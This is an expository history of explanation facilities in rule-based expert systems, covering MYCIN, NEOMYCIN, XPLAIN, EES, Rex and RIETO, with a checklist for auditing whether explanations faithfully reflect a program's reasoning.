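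A third group of clauses, which Clancey calls restrictions, guards against misreading the evidence. In one rule, a rash of tiny spots counts as evidence for *Neisseria* only if the patient does not have leukaemia, which could explain the rash by itself. The trace lists the two conditions side by side, as though the absence of leukaemia were a second sign of *Neisseria*.

Rule 086 concludes that an organism may be one of two types if its response to oxygen is unknown and the culture is more than two days old. MYCIN tries this rule only after the ordinary rules on the subject, so "unknown" means that none of those reached a conclusion. The reasoning is that an organism that has not yet grown may be one that grows slowly. The printed rule doesn't include this reasoning or show that MYCIN tries the rule after the others.

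### The order in which people typed the rules

In another consultation MYCIN asks about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection caught in hospital, a throat infection, an ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. MYCIN tried the rules behind these questions, numbered between 511 and 578, in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary", so a student who looked for a strategy behind it would be wasting time.

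The order of the rules had no medical reason behind it, unlike the other hidden features, whose reasons the rule authors failed to record. The faithful answer to "why did you ask about burns last?" is that the burns rule had the highest number. Any medical answer would be made up, even if it sounded sensible. MYCIN applied all the relevant rules anyway, so their order affected the questions much more than the diagnosis.

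### Why the rule is true

Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay about a single rule: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. (In 1993 he recalled the age as 7.) He understood all the words but could not see why the rule was correct. MYCIN contained none of the explanation, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, a change most people would want to avoid.

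MYCIN could apply its rule against giving tetracycline to children without the reason for it, which is that the drug can stain their teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can also tell when to break the rule. If a child may die of an infection that tetracycline would cure, saving the child matters more than preventing stained teeth.

Clancey doubts that the expert reasoned through bone and teeth and then left those steps out. When his group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. A justification added later may therefore be medically sound without describing how any expert or program reasoned.

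He found that MYCIN's rules rested on four kinds of justification:

| Kind | What supports the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The properties of a class | A Gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* (0.6) |
| Cause | A process linking condition and conclusion | Steroids weaken the body's defences against bacteria it normally carries |
| World fact | Common knowledge | A male patient is not pregnant |
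| Domain fact | A definition within the subject | A drug taken by mouth and poorly absorbed was not adequately administered |

For three of these, naming the kind of rule is a reasonable explanation by itself. Causal rules need more, and how much more depends on how well the causal link is understood. Some rest on a correlation that nobody understands, some on a known complication whose details are unclear, and some on a well-understood mechanism. Most of MYCIN's causal rules are in the second group. MYCIN's rule language had no way to label any of these differences.

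### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three layers. Strategy is the plan for ordering goals and hypotheses. Structure is the set of categories, such as common and unusual causes of a disease, that lets a plan refer to the subject matter. Support is the justification for an individual rule.

For the steroids rule, the strategy is to look for factors that would widen the range of possible diagnoses. The structure classes steroids among the things that make a patient a compromised host, and the three bacteria among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. The support is the causal argument that steroids impair the immune response and leave the patient vulnerable to infection by bacteria already living in the body.

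A second rule shows how much structure can be missing. It holds that a white blood cell count below 2.5 is evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.5) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5). Clancey expands it into a chain:

1. The count is below 2.5, so the patient has leukopenia, a shortage of white cells.
2. Leukopenia is a form of immunosuppression.
3. An immunosuppressed patient is a compromised host.
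4. A compromised host is prone to infection by organisms normally found in the body.
5. Those organisms include Gram-negative rods and Enterobacteriaceae.
6. *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella* belong to these groups.

MYCIN went straight from the first line of the chain to the last. It had no entry for leukopenia, and its knowledge base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The chain makes sense to a student because the steps in between are general and also explain the steroids rule. In 1993 Clancey still thought the three layers were sound, but he regretted calling strategy "domain-independent" when he meant that it was general enough to apply in many domains.

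### Explaining infections with a script

Clancey wrote a program that supplied medical reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules about bacterial meningitis. It used a script, the usual sequence of a bacterial infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program restated each item of patient data as evidence for one or more of these steps. To explain a rule, it removed the context and screening clauses, which usually left a single condition, and then printed that condition's place in the script.

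For the rule about alcoholism, it printed two sentences. The first was that alcoholism gives organisms from the throat and mouth access to the lungs, because the patient breathes in secretions. The second was that an alcoholic is a compromised host and so susceptible to infection. Readers had to know already that the bacterium normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels through the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

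MYCIN reaches its diagnosis without using this script. Rule 535 goes from alcoholism to *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2) in one step. Clancey considered rewriting the rules so that MYCIN would reason through the script, but decided against it. Physicians cannot directly confirm many of the script's steps in a patient, and they often infer the route of infection from the diagnosis instead of the other way round. He thought physicians used causal arguments mainly to explain an odd finding or to check that a finished diagnosis made sense.

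The program's output is therefore a justification that someone added after writing the rule. It starts from a condition that MYCIN used, so it cannot cite evidence that played no part in the rule. But it omits the requirement that the patient be over 17, which could have kept the rule from applying. The two sentences also leave out the organism and the certainty factor, so they would have read the same if a typing error had changed the factor from 0.3 to 0.9. An honest display would separate MYCIN's use of the patient's alcoholism as evidence from the medical reason for using it.

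An explanation can be satisfying even if it is medically wrong. Students had long learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research discredited the explanation, but Clancey still considered it a useful memory aid.

### Making the strategy explicit in NEOMYCIN

Strategy was a better candidate for faithful explanation, because a program can run on an explicit strategy. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes a reorganised and extended version of MYCIN's knowledge base, designed as a psychological model of diagnosis for use in teaching. The reorganisation took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote the original rules, who had to help work out what their clauses were for.

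Davis had already given MYCIN metarules, which are rules about the use of other rules. One stated that for a pelvic abscess, rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae should come before rules mentioning Gram-positive rods, with a certainty factor of 0.4. The metarule gives this order but leaves out the reason, which is that Enterobacteriaceae cause pelvic infections more often and a diagnostician should consider common causes first. NEOMYCIN stores the medical facts and the diagnostic strategy separately. It lists the common and unusual causes of each disease, and general metarules tell the program to pursue the common causes and then the unusual ones. For bacterial meningitis, the metarule for unusual causes retrieves Gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*.

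Hasling, Clancey and Rennels built NEOMYCIN's explanation commands, described in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (1983). By then NEOMYCIN had 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules for carrying them out, none of which mentioned medicine. Each metarule has a premise, which determines when it applies, and an action, which often starts another task. NEOMYCIN logs every task it starts and every metarule that succeeds, along with the finding or hypothesis involved. WHY prints the current task and the premise of the metarule that led to the question. HOW prints the actions of the metarules that carry out a task.

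In one example, a 42-year-old woman has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea, and NEOMYCIN asks how severe the headache is. When the user asks WHY, it replies that it is trying to characterise the data it has just obtained and develop the list of possible diagnoses, and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. The user can also request an abstract version, which replaces "headache" with "the recent finding", so a student could apply it to any symptom.

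The log also lets NEOMYCIN give different reasons for questions that serve the same task but were chosen by different metarules. It asks about fever while testing for infection because fever is "strongly associated" with infection. Later it asks whether Mary has had granulomas, small areas of inflamed tissue, because they make tuberculosis "more likely".

These explanations are faithful in a way the infection script is not, because NEOMYCIN prints the same metarules it used to choose its questions. Editing a metarule therefore changes both the program's behaviour and its explanations. But the explanations are faithful only to NEOMYCIN. MYCIN might have asked Mary the same question because of a rule's number, and then NEOMYCIN's explanation would be wrong for MYCIN.

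The wording can still shift the meaning. For users who identify themselves as system experts, NEOMYCIN prints that fever "triggers" infection. For medical experts, it replaces "triggers" with "is strongly associated with". The first phrase describes what makes the program consider a hypothesis, but the second is a medical claim, and a physician might dispute it without realising that it stands for an instruction to the program.

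Hasling and colleagues list things NEOMYCIN still could not explain, including why its metarules came in a particular order and what justified them. Clancey gives an example in which the program examined alternatives at the same level of the disease hierarchy before going down to subtypes, but this preference existed only in the order of the metarules. Making more of the reasoning explicit can also cause problems. Clancey pointed out in 1993 that if a builder replaces "ask general questions first" with the exact circumstances that justify it, such as being in a hurry, the program has to find out whether those circumstances hold, and it may no longer apply the rule in cases where it would have helped.

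### Building the strategy into the language

In *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, Chandrasekaran (1990) describes another approach, which he developed with Michael Tanner and John Josephson. They thought general-purpose rules were too low-level for writing expert systems. The builder has to translate a strategy into rules, and the explanation program then has to translate it back. They proposed a separate programming language for each common type of problem, with the strategy built in. In a language for classification, for instance, the program establishes or rejects a category and then moves on to its subcategories, so a trace already shows these steps.

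The test case was the Mission Planning Assistant, a prototype that planned air attacks. An earlier planner for the same task filled in the parts of a plan in an order fixed by a template, so it could not explain its strategy. The new program had about 200 components, each with a defined role. When a user asked about a decision, the component that had made it gave the explanation, and the user could then question the component that had called that one.

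In one example, the program considers the A-10 aircraft for a 1 p.m. attack on a missile site. It explains that it is selecting an aircraft, that the threat is unsuitable because there are surface-to-air missiles, that conditions are perfect because the weather is good, and that the threat rules out the A-10. In the program code, which Chandrasekaran also prints, conditions count as perfect only if the weather is good and it is not night, but the explanation leaves out the second requirement. That requirement did not affect the decision here, since the missiles were enough to exclude the aircraft. In a case without missiles, a planner would not learn from the explanation that a favourable rating depended on daylight.

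The explanation also omits why missiles make the A-10 unsuitable, because a built-in strategy does not justify individual rules. Even the strategic explanations did not relate the program's steps to the user's problem. The same laboratory's program for identifying antibodies in blood combined four of these problem types, and could in principle have explained itself in terms of matching and classification. Chandrasekaran and his co-authors acknowledged that it would still not have explained how those steps contributed to the diagnosis.

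### MYCIN's choice of drugs

The trace showed some rules without the reasons for them, and it also left out much of how drugs were chosen. LISP code that TEIRESIAS could not explain handled much of the task of covering the likely organisms with few drugs and few side effects.

A physician could therefore trace why MYCIN included *E. coli* among the organisms to treat and could read the rule against tetracycline for young children. But if MYCIN recommended one drug where the physician would have used two, the trace did not show why. A long and accurate account of the diagnosis might easily give the impression that MYCIN had also explained the prescription.

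Davis saw two possible remedies. Builders could write everything as rules, though he doubted that rules suited every task, or give the explanation program a separate framework for each type of reasoning. Clancey's 1977 paper, *An antibiotic therapy selector which provides for explanations*, dealt directly with the drug problem. To explain a choice among drugs, a selector needs a different kind of record than a goal tree, one that lists the candidates it considered, the criterion that eliminated each one, and the point at which it chose fewer drugs over better coverage.

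NEOMYCIN had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its explanations had gaps wherever its developers had left decisions inside program functions. The developers rewrote two of MYCIN's functions, for acquiring data and for applying rules, as tasks and metarules. Hasling and colleagues report that the explanations then reflected the system's activities more accurately.

### A checklist for auditing a rule base

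Clancey ends his analysis with questions to ask about any knowledge-based system, including what each clause is for and why the clauses are in that order. The following checks are based on his questions and the faults described above.

1. **Move each clause.** Reorder the conditions of a rule and rerun some stored cases. If only the questions change, the order was controlling the consultation, and someone should write down the plan.
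2. **Look for repeated openings.** One rule that begins with three odd clauses may be an accident. Forty rules that begin with the same three point to a strategy.
3. **Test each screen for exceptions.** Ask whether the first condition guarantees the answer to the second or only makes it likely. If it is only likely, find out what happens to the exceptional patient.
4. **Renumber the rules.** Anything that changes when the rules run in a different order is due to their numbering, and the explanation should not give a medical reason for it.
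5. **Label the link.** Record whether the rule rests on identification, cause, a world fact or a domain fact. For a causal rule, add the reason and the circumstances in which a specialist would break the rule.
6. **Name the missing middle terms.** If an expert explains a rule with a concept that the system lacks, as with leukopenia, add the concept or mark the explanation as outside knowledge.
7. **Check whether terms have drifted.** In MYCIN, "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. A trace can print such a word correctly while the reader takes it in the wrong sense.
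8. **Ask what produced each priority number.** MOLGEN, a program that planned genetics experiments, followed a strategy of delaying commitments, but the strategy existed only as numerical priorities. An explanation program could have reported only that one task had a higher number than another.
9. **List every decision made in program code.** For each one, log the options and the reason for the choice, or have the system tell the user that its explanation does not cover that decision.
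10. **Trace every sentence of the explanation to its source.** Mark whether it comes from the log of the case, from the knowledge base, or from material that the program did not use to reach its answer.

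## Recording the reasons behind the rules when the system is built

Clancey had to work out the reasons behind MYCIN's rules after other people had written them. An alternative is to save the reasons while building the program. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system that generated the code of a medical advisor from a store of medical knowledge and recorded why it put each step there.

### Canned text and text derived from code

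Many programs explained themselves with canned text. A program for adult patients might print "THE PATIENT IS TOO YOUNG TO BE TREATED BY THIS PROGRAM" when someone entered an infant's data. Canned text is easy to add to a small program, but it goes out of date when the code changes, and programmers must anticipate every question a user might ask. The program also has no representation of what its stored sentences mean, so it cannot draw an analogy between two explanations or give the same explanation at a different level of detail.

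MYCIN instead generated its text from its rules and trace, so the text changed whenever the rules did. In 1977 Swartout had added such explanations to the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which Pauker, Silverman and Gorry had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Digitalis is a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. Its toxic dose is not far above the useful one, so the program checked for conditions that make a patient more sensitive to the drug and lowered the dose if it found any.

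Its description of the check for high calcium, slightly shortened, was:

- If serum calcium is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, set the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75 and add hypercalcemia to the reasons of reduction.
- Otherwise, remove hypercalcemia from the reasons of reduction and set the factor to 1.00.

The printout for myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, was harder to follow. For a patient with the disease, it listed adding myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removing it from the "degradable conditions", setting a factor of reduction to 0.67, and adding myxedema to the reasons of reduction. Only the 0.67 affects the dose, and the other steps are record-keeping. Neither printout includes a statement that the program is about to lower the dose, so a doctor has to guess this from a factor below 1.

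If the doctor typed "why?" when the program asked for the calcium level, the program replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The reply is correct but leaves out the medical reason. High calcium increases the heart's automaticity, which is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis also increases automaticity, and the two together can cause ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. The explanation routines could not give this reason because they translated the program's code, which did not contain it.

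### How XPLAIN writes a program

XPLAIN has five parts:

- The **domain model** holds facts about what causes what, such as the effect of high calcium on automaticity.
- The **domain principles** are general methods, such as how to allow for a patient's sensitivity to a drug.
- The **writer** is an automatic programmer, which combines the facts and methods into a working program.
- The **refinement structure** is the tree of goals that the writer leaves behind, from the most general goal down to single operations.
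- The **English generator** uses this tree to answer questions.

Swartout compares the division between facts and methods to medical training. Students spend two years learning how the body works and another two watching experienced doctors decide how to treat patients. The domain model records that too much digitalis can cause fibrillation, but contains nothing about how to prevent it.

The writer produces the calcium and potassium checks as follows:

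1. It starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and divides it into subgoals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
2. It looks for a principle that can achieve this subgoal and finds one for anticipating the toxicity of any drug.
3. The principle includes a pattern, called the domain rationale, that defines what counts as a sensitivity. Some finding must cause a dangerous change, and a raised level of the drug must cause the same change. The writer compares this pattern with the domain model. High calcium and low potassium both fit, because each increases automaticity and can lead to fibrillation, as digitalis can.
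4. The principle also includes a method with blanks: if the finding exists, reduce the dose of the drug, and otherwise maintain it. The writer fills in the blanks once for calcium and once for potassium.
5. A patient may have both conditions, so the writer needs another principle to combine the two checks. It runs one after the other, and each can reduce the dose. Before doing so it confirms that neither condition causes the other, since the program would then be reducing the dose twice for one underlying problem. It also confirms that having both is worse than having one.
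6. It requires each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below 1. If the program subtracted a fixed amount each time, several reductions could produce a negative dose.
7. It keeps dividing the remaining goals until it reaches built-in operations such as multiplication.

In one run of the finished program, the patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. If potassium were also low, and its constant were also 0.8, the dose would fall to 0.16.

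When the program prompts for the potassium level and the doctor types "why?", the generator finds the current step in the refinement structure. It gives the goal above that step, then the domain rationale with the matching facts filled in, then the method. The doctor reads that the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity, that low potassium increases automaticity and may lead to ventricular fibrillation, that digitalis also increases automaticity, and that the system therefore reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that includes the similarity to potassium, because it records what it has already explained.

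The principles also made it easier to hide record-keeping steps from physicians. A builder could label a step in a principle as of interest only to programmers, and the program writer copied that label to all the code it generated from the step. The explanation generator then skipped the labeled steps when the user was a physician. Without the program writer, someone would have had to label each of these steps in the finished program separately.

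XPLAIN can also explain a principle in general terms. It describes looking for findings that cause a dangerous change that digitalis also causes, then lists the findings it considered. In Swartout's 1981 paper, the general explanation lists calcium and potassium, while the explanation translated from the code also lists damage to the heart muscle. In the 1983 article, both explanations list all three. The two kinds of explanation should draw on the same matches, so the 1981 pair probably came from different versions of the program.

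### How closely the justification is tied to the program

The finished program never uses the domain model. It compares the calcium level with 11 and multiplies the dose by 0.8, without drawing on any knowledge of automaticity. The justification therefore describes why the writer included the check, rather than a step in the patient's consultation. The refinement structure records the writer including it.

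XPLAIN's domain model is more closely connected to its program than Clancey's infection script was to MYCIN, which never used the script. If someone deleted the link between high calcium and automaticity from the domain model and ran the program writer again, the new program would no longer check calcium.

The justifications are sure to match the program only if every change goes through XPLAIN's automatic program writer. Swartout notes that XPLAIN writes the program once, before any physician uses it. If a programmer later edited the finished code by hand, the refinement structure would still describe the old version, and the justification could become as outdated as a canned sentence. XPLAIN also accepts parts that a programmer has written by hand. It can translate these into English but has no record of the reasons for them, so for those parts the doctor gets only the kind of explanation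 the old advisor gave.

XPLAIN's recorded reasons also do not cover its choice of numbers. The links in the domain model have no numerical weights, and when the program needs weights, the writer prompts the developer for them. XPLAIN can print the formula that reduced the dose from 0.25 to 0.20, but it has no recorded reason for the factor of 0.8, so a doctor can learn why the dose was reduced but not why it was reduced by a fifth. Its score for signs of toxicity has the same gap. The score gives highly specific signs a weight of 4, moderately specific signs 2 and non-specific signs 1. The cardiologists whom Swartout's group consulted did look for signs in these three classes, but the refinement structure does not explain why a highly specific sign should count exactly four times as much as a non-specific one.

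XPLAIN also cannot explain the conditions the writer checked before combining two reductions. Swartout had regarded these conditions as programming matters, but he concedes that whether two effects add together is a medical question and that a doctor should be able to ask about it.

### When the medical knowledge is wrong

When Swartout's group tried to fit myxedema into the new system as a sensitivity, they realised that its effect did not add to the others in the way the principle required. They went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. It therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast a patient excretes the drug. The old printout, with its factor of 0.67, had faithfully described the program's calculation, but that calculation was medically wrong.

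Swartout presents this as an advantage of automatic programming, because it forces builders to think harder about their methods. The old program had never required anyone to state how myxedema acted on the heart. But XPLAIN cannot check its domain model against medicine. If a builder had added a false link from myxedema to increased automaticity, with an additive effect, the writer would have generated the reduction, and the generator would have printed a fluent justification that was faithful to the program's reasoning but medically false. A cardiologist would still find it easier to dispute the statement that myxedema increases automaticity than a bare factor of 0.67.

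Swartout's group was also trying to reproduce the intent of an existing program, so they knew in advance roughly which checks the writer should produce. The justifications therefore give the reasons his group put into the domain model, which may differ from the reasons of the people who designed the original advisor.

Stored reasons can also help a system's builders find errors of this kind. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (Smith, Mitchell and colleagues, 1985) describes a system that uses justifications to find explanations for its own failures. When a failure occurs, the system searches the justifications for beliefs that may be faulty, so a justification that reveals a wrong belief is more useful here than one that sounds right.

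### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout continued the work at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where he and his colleagues built the Explainable Expert Systems framework, or EES. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985) argue that expert systems are hard both to explain and to maintain because they do not represent the knowledge and reasoning behind their design. In EES, a builder who wants to change the system edits that knowledge and has the automatic program writer regenerate the program.

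The project's final report, Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems*, describes how the framework separates the kinds of knowledge that ordinary rules mix together. It keeps facts about the subject and definitions of terms apart from methods. Each method is a plan that describes the goal it can achieve and lists the steps. The program writer combines the two bodies of knowledge and saves a design history, which has the same role as XPLAIN's refinement structure. According to Swartout, Paris and Moore in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, the developers aimed to capture justifications of the system's actions, its general strategies, and the meaning of its terms. They did not try to record every design decision.

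The EES writer can also restate a goal when no plan matches it. The main example is the Program Enhancement Advisor, which recommends improvements to Lisp programs. Suppose a user wants a program that is easier to maintain. The writer has a plan for improving any characteristic of a program, which is to apply transformations that enhance it. Filling in "maintainability" gives a new goal, to apply transformations that enhance maintainability, and no plan matches that goal. The writer then restates it in three stages:

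1. The knowledge base divides transformations into local ones, which concern a single expression, and distributed ones, which involve several places in the program. The writer replaces the goal with one goal for each type.
2. No plan matches the goal for local transformations either. But the knowledge base defines a transformation as enhancing maintainability if the new construct has a more general use than the old one. The writer substitutes this definition into the goal.
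3. The writer lists the individual transformations that fit the definition. One replaces the command `setq`, which can assign a value only to a simple variable, with `setf`, which can assign one to many other storage locations as well. There is a plan for applying this transformation, so the writer can now generate the code.

The design history contains each of these stages, so a user can see that the recommendation depends on equating maintainability with generality. Paris acknowledges in a footnote that some readers will not think `setf` makes a program easier to maintain. The explanation cannot settle that disagreement, but it lets a programmer identify the definition they disagree with. A conventional rule to replace `setq` with `setf` would not include the reasoning behind the replacement.

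### Answering follow-up questions

XPLAIN composed each answer with a fixed procedure. EES plans its answers and saves the plan to interpret the user's next question. In a dialogue that Paris reproduces, the system recommends replacing `setq` with `setf`, and the user asks why. It replies that it is trying to make the user's program easier to maintain and that this change does so. The user asks "why?" again. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to improve maintainability, even though the user had asked for that improvement. EES interprets the question as being about its last statement, and gives the definition based on generality.

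The user then asks what a generalized variable is, gets a definition, and types "Huh?" The program checks its saved plan, which shows that it has just tried to explain the term with a definition, and gives examples instead.

To get the user to adopt the change, the planner searches a library of strategies. Each strategy has conditions for its use, an essential part and, in some cases, optional parts. In the strategy for recommending an action, the recommendation is essential and persuasion is optional. The program first prints only the recommendation. When the user asks why, the planner pursues the goal of persuading them.

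To persuade the user, the planner searches the design history for goals that the replacement serves. It finds six, ranging from applying this one transformation to enhancing the program as a whole. The user is known to share two of them, enhancing the program and enhancing its maintainability, and the planner chooses maintainability because it is more specific. If the planner has to assume that the user shares a goal, it records the assumption.

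Paris writes that explanations generated from the underlying knowledge bases are "always guaranteed to be accurate". The guarantee covers what the system knows and how it derived its advice, but not how it interprets the question, which depends on rules of thumb. If the user had wanted to know why the program was using transformations at all, the definition of maintainability would have been accurate but would not have answered the question. The user could ask again, and EES was better able to handle that than its predecessors.

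### The work involved and how much got built

Swartout found that generating the program took little extra work once he had represented the knowledge well enough to generate explanations. He had expected a program that writes programs to be much harder to build than an expert system, and had originally planned to write the record of the program's development by hand. He changed his mind when he saw that most of the effort went into representing the knowledge. He suspected that the same would be true of other systems, but XPLAIN was a favourable case because it did not deal with several hard problems in automatic programming, such as choosing between alternative implementations, recovering from dead ends and making the code efficient.

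He also considered leaving the expert system as it was and having another program work out the reasons from the finished code. This would let builders explain systems that weren't designed with explanation in mind. But the second program would need much the same facts and principles as XPLAIN, and more than one of them might fit a given piece of code. The program could then produce a reason that fits the code but has nothing to do with why someone wrote it.

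XPLAIN generated the parts of the advisor that anticipate toxicity and assess it. It covered only three sensitivities. The old program checked six, but Swartout had concluded that two of those, thyroid function and advanced age, did not belong on the list. By 1983 XPLAIN still lacked the routines for judging whether the drug was helping the patient, adjusting the dose in response, and calculating excretion, which should account for myxedema. Without them it could not manage a patient's treatment from beginning to end, though Swartout expected no major conceptual difficulty in adding them.

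EES had a wider range of uses. Paris lists the Lisp advisor and two prototypes, one built with the Digital Equipment Corporation to diagnose faults in computer networks and one built with Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles for cardiologists in intensive care. She calls all three "demonstration-size". Moore and Paris add a system for diagnosing faults in a space station, and report reusing many of the explanation strategies from one subject to another. This suggests that a builder would not have to repeat all the work for each new system. It does not show how much work it would take to formalise the knowledge for a system as large as those in everyday use.

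### Engineers and users

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, objected that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They thought a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information, so they proposed reconstructive explanation.

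The criticism fits the old Digitalis Advisor well but XPLAIN less well, since XPLAIN hides record-keeping from physicians and adds medical reasons that the running program does not use. EES goes further by rephrasing an explanation when the user does not understand it. But its explanations could still sound as if engineers had written them. In the Lisp dialogue, the definition of maintainability refers to a transformation's "right-hand-side use" and "left-hand-side use", terms that come from how the knowledge base stores transformations. Swartout calls XPLAIN's explanations superior to the old ones, and Paris calls the EES text planner one of the most sophisticated available. Both support their claims with sample output, but neither reports a test in which doctors or programmers understood more or made better decisions.

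Some of what users need is also missing from any record of how the program was written. Swartout gives the example of an advisor that, at 11 p.m., recommends withholding digitalis for three hours and then giving 0.25 mg. Following this exactly would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m. Digitalis stays in the body for a long time, so a few hours make little difference, and a doctor would probably give the dose earlier. XPLAIN could justify the recommendation but could not indicate how much the timing mattered.

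Swartout even considered letting the program give explanations so simplified that they were wrong. The old advisor reduced the dose by a fixed percentage if potassium fell below a threshold, while the latest version based the size of the reduction on how low the potassium was. The threshold is easier to understand, so he suggested that XPLAIN could keep old versions of a program and use them as "white lies", explaining the threshold first and the sliding scale afterwards. A doctor who read only the first explanation would expect the wrong dose for a patient whose potassium was only slightly low. The program could reduce this risk by first stating that it was describing an earlier version.

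Writing the reasons beside the rules is a much easier way to store them. Decision Model and Notation, a standard for describing business decisions, lets an author attach a comment to each row of a decision table and link a decision to its authority, such as a regulation. The comments don't affect how the table is evaluated, so an author can change a threshold and leave the old reason next to it. Swartout found the same weakness in canned text.

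## Explaining an answer by a different route from the one that found it

XPLAIN and EES drew their explanations from the knowledge that had also generated the program. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), Michael Wick and William Thompson dropped that requirement and treated explanation as "complex problem solving" in its own right. Their prototype, Rex (Reconstructive Explainer), leaves the expert system unchanged and constructs an explanation after the system reaches its conclusion.

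### How Rex builds an explanation

Rex has its own store of knowledge about the subject, mainly about causes, which the expert system does not use. Lacave and Diez describe the process in four steps:

1. The expert system solves the problem and produces a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter decides which parts of the reasoning to pass on.
3. The explainer searches its own knowledge for concepts that justify those clues.
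4. Another module puts the result into English.

Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues add in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that the search builds a causal chain from the input data to the conclusion.

For the car program, an explainer of this kind might receive three clues: the engine spluttered, the gauge read half full, and the program diagnosed a clogged filter. Its own knowledge might include the facts that a clogged filter keeps petrol from the carburettor and that an engine short of petrol splutters and stops. It could then print that there was petrol in the tank, but a clogged filter kept it from the carburettor, so the engine spluttered and stopped. The program's rules don't mention a carburettor, and they lead from symptoms to cause, the reverse of this account.

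Kühn and Birk (1993) write in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* that Rex lets its operators set how closely the explanation follows the trace, so that different audiences can get different accounts. In the car program, an explanation tightly coupled to the trace could cite only facts that the rules had used, while a loosely coupled one could also cite the fuel-pressure reading that no rule used.

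Rex takes a lot of work to build because of the extra knowledge it needs. Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, understood Wick and Thompson to want an explainer that could solve the original problem by itself, and thought this was unnecessary. Barzilay and colleagues object that Rex repeats much of the expert system's work, such as finding causal chains, so someone has to encode similar knowledge twice.

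### Arguments for a second route

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, argues that human experts explain themselves in much the same way. They remember few details of how they solved a problem, so they combine those with related knowledge, such as material from textbooks. Davis had already noted, when he built TEIRESIAS, that people's accounts of how they solve problems differ from how they actually solve them. Wick suggests that this freedom to depart from the original reasoning may be part of why human explanations are so good.

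The comparison with people supports using reconstruction to make explanations clear, but not to make them accurate. People reconstruct their reasons partly because they have forgotten them, which does not apply to a program that logs every rule it uses.

A better argument is that the route to an answer can be a poor way to understand it. Kühn and Birk point out that a trace contains information tailored to computation. Southwick adds that an expert system generally searches its whole knowledge base, while a person jumps to a hypothesis from incomplete information. He suggests keeping one body of knowledge for reasoning and another, built from the user's concepts, for explaining. BLAH, a 1980 system, had already partly done this by dividing its knowledge base into a system's view and a user's view.

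Rex also lets builders choose whatever reasoning method works best and worry less about whether users can follow it. Davis, by contrast, had concluded that builders must plan for explanation from the start, and XPLAIN required them to generate the whole program automatically.

Finally, a second derivation can expose mistakes. Wick compares this to describing a problem at work to someone and realizing halfway through that you had missed something. In Clancey's medical example, a physician suspects that *Streptococcus viridans* has infected a patient's heart. The bacterium normally lives in the mouth, so the physician asks how it reached the heart and whether the patient has had dental work recently. If the physician can't find a route, he or she should reconsider the diagnosis.

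Wick expected the same check to work on rules that a program had learned from experience, since trying to justify such a rule might reveal exceptions. The pneumonia program's rule that asthmatics are at lower risk is a good test. An explainer looking for a reason could find that doctors treat asthmatics aggressively. It could then report that the rule therefore fails for patients who are sent home, but if it stopped at the first plausible reason, it would make a dangerous rule look well founded.

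Wick also suggests that a system could become significantly more confident in a hypothesis if several problem-solving methods support it. This is reasonable only if the methods rely on different evidence. Under MYCIN's formula, two independent pieces of evidence, each with a certainty factor of 0.6, combine to 0.84. If both methods depend on the same doubtful fact, the second adds no evidence, so the figure should stay at 0.6.

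### An explainer that ignores the trace

Kühn and Birk's program RIETO, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, explains plans for shaping metal parts on a lathe. Each plan lists a series of cuts and gives each cut's tool, cutting speed and feed (how far the tool advances per rotation). RIETO needs only the problem, the finished plan and a knowledge base, not the trace, so it can explain a plan that a person wrote as easily as one that a computer produced.

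When a user asks why a setting has a certain value, RIETO looks for a rule or recommendation that passes four tests:

1. Its conclusion concerns that setting.
2. Its conditions hold for this part.
3. It agrees with the rest of the plan as well as with the value in question.
4. It is the most specific to this case of those that pass the other tests.

One recommendation, for example, is to keep the speed below 800 and the feed below 0.8 when making rough cuts in cast iron, because the tool otherwise wears quickly. If a plan sets the speed at 500 and the feed at 0.9, the recommendation supports the speed, but RIETO will not cite it because the feed is too high.

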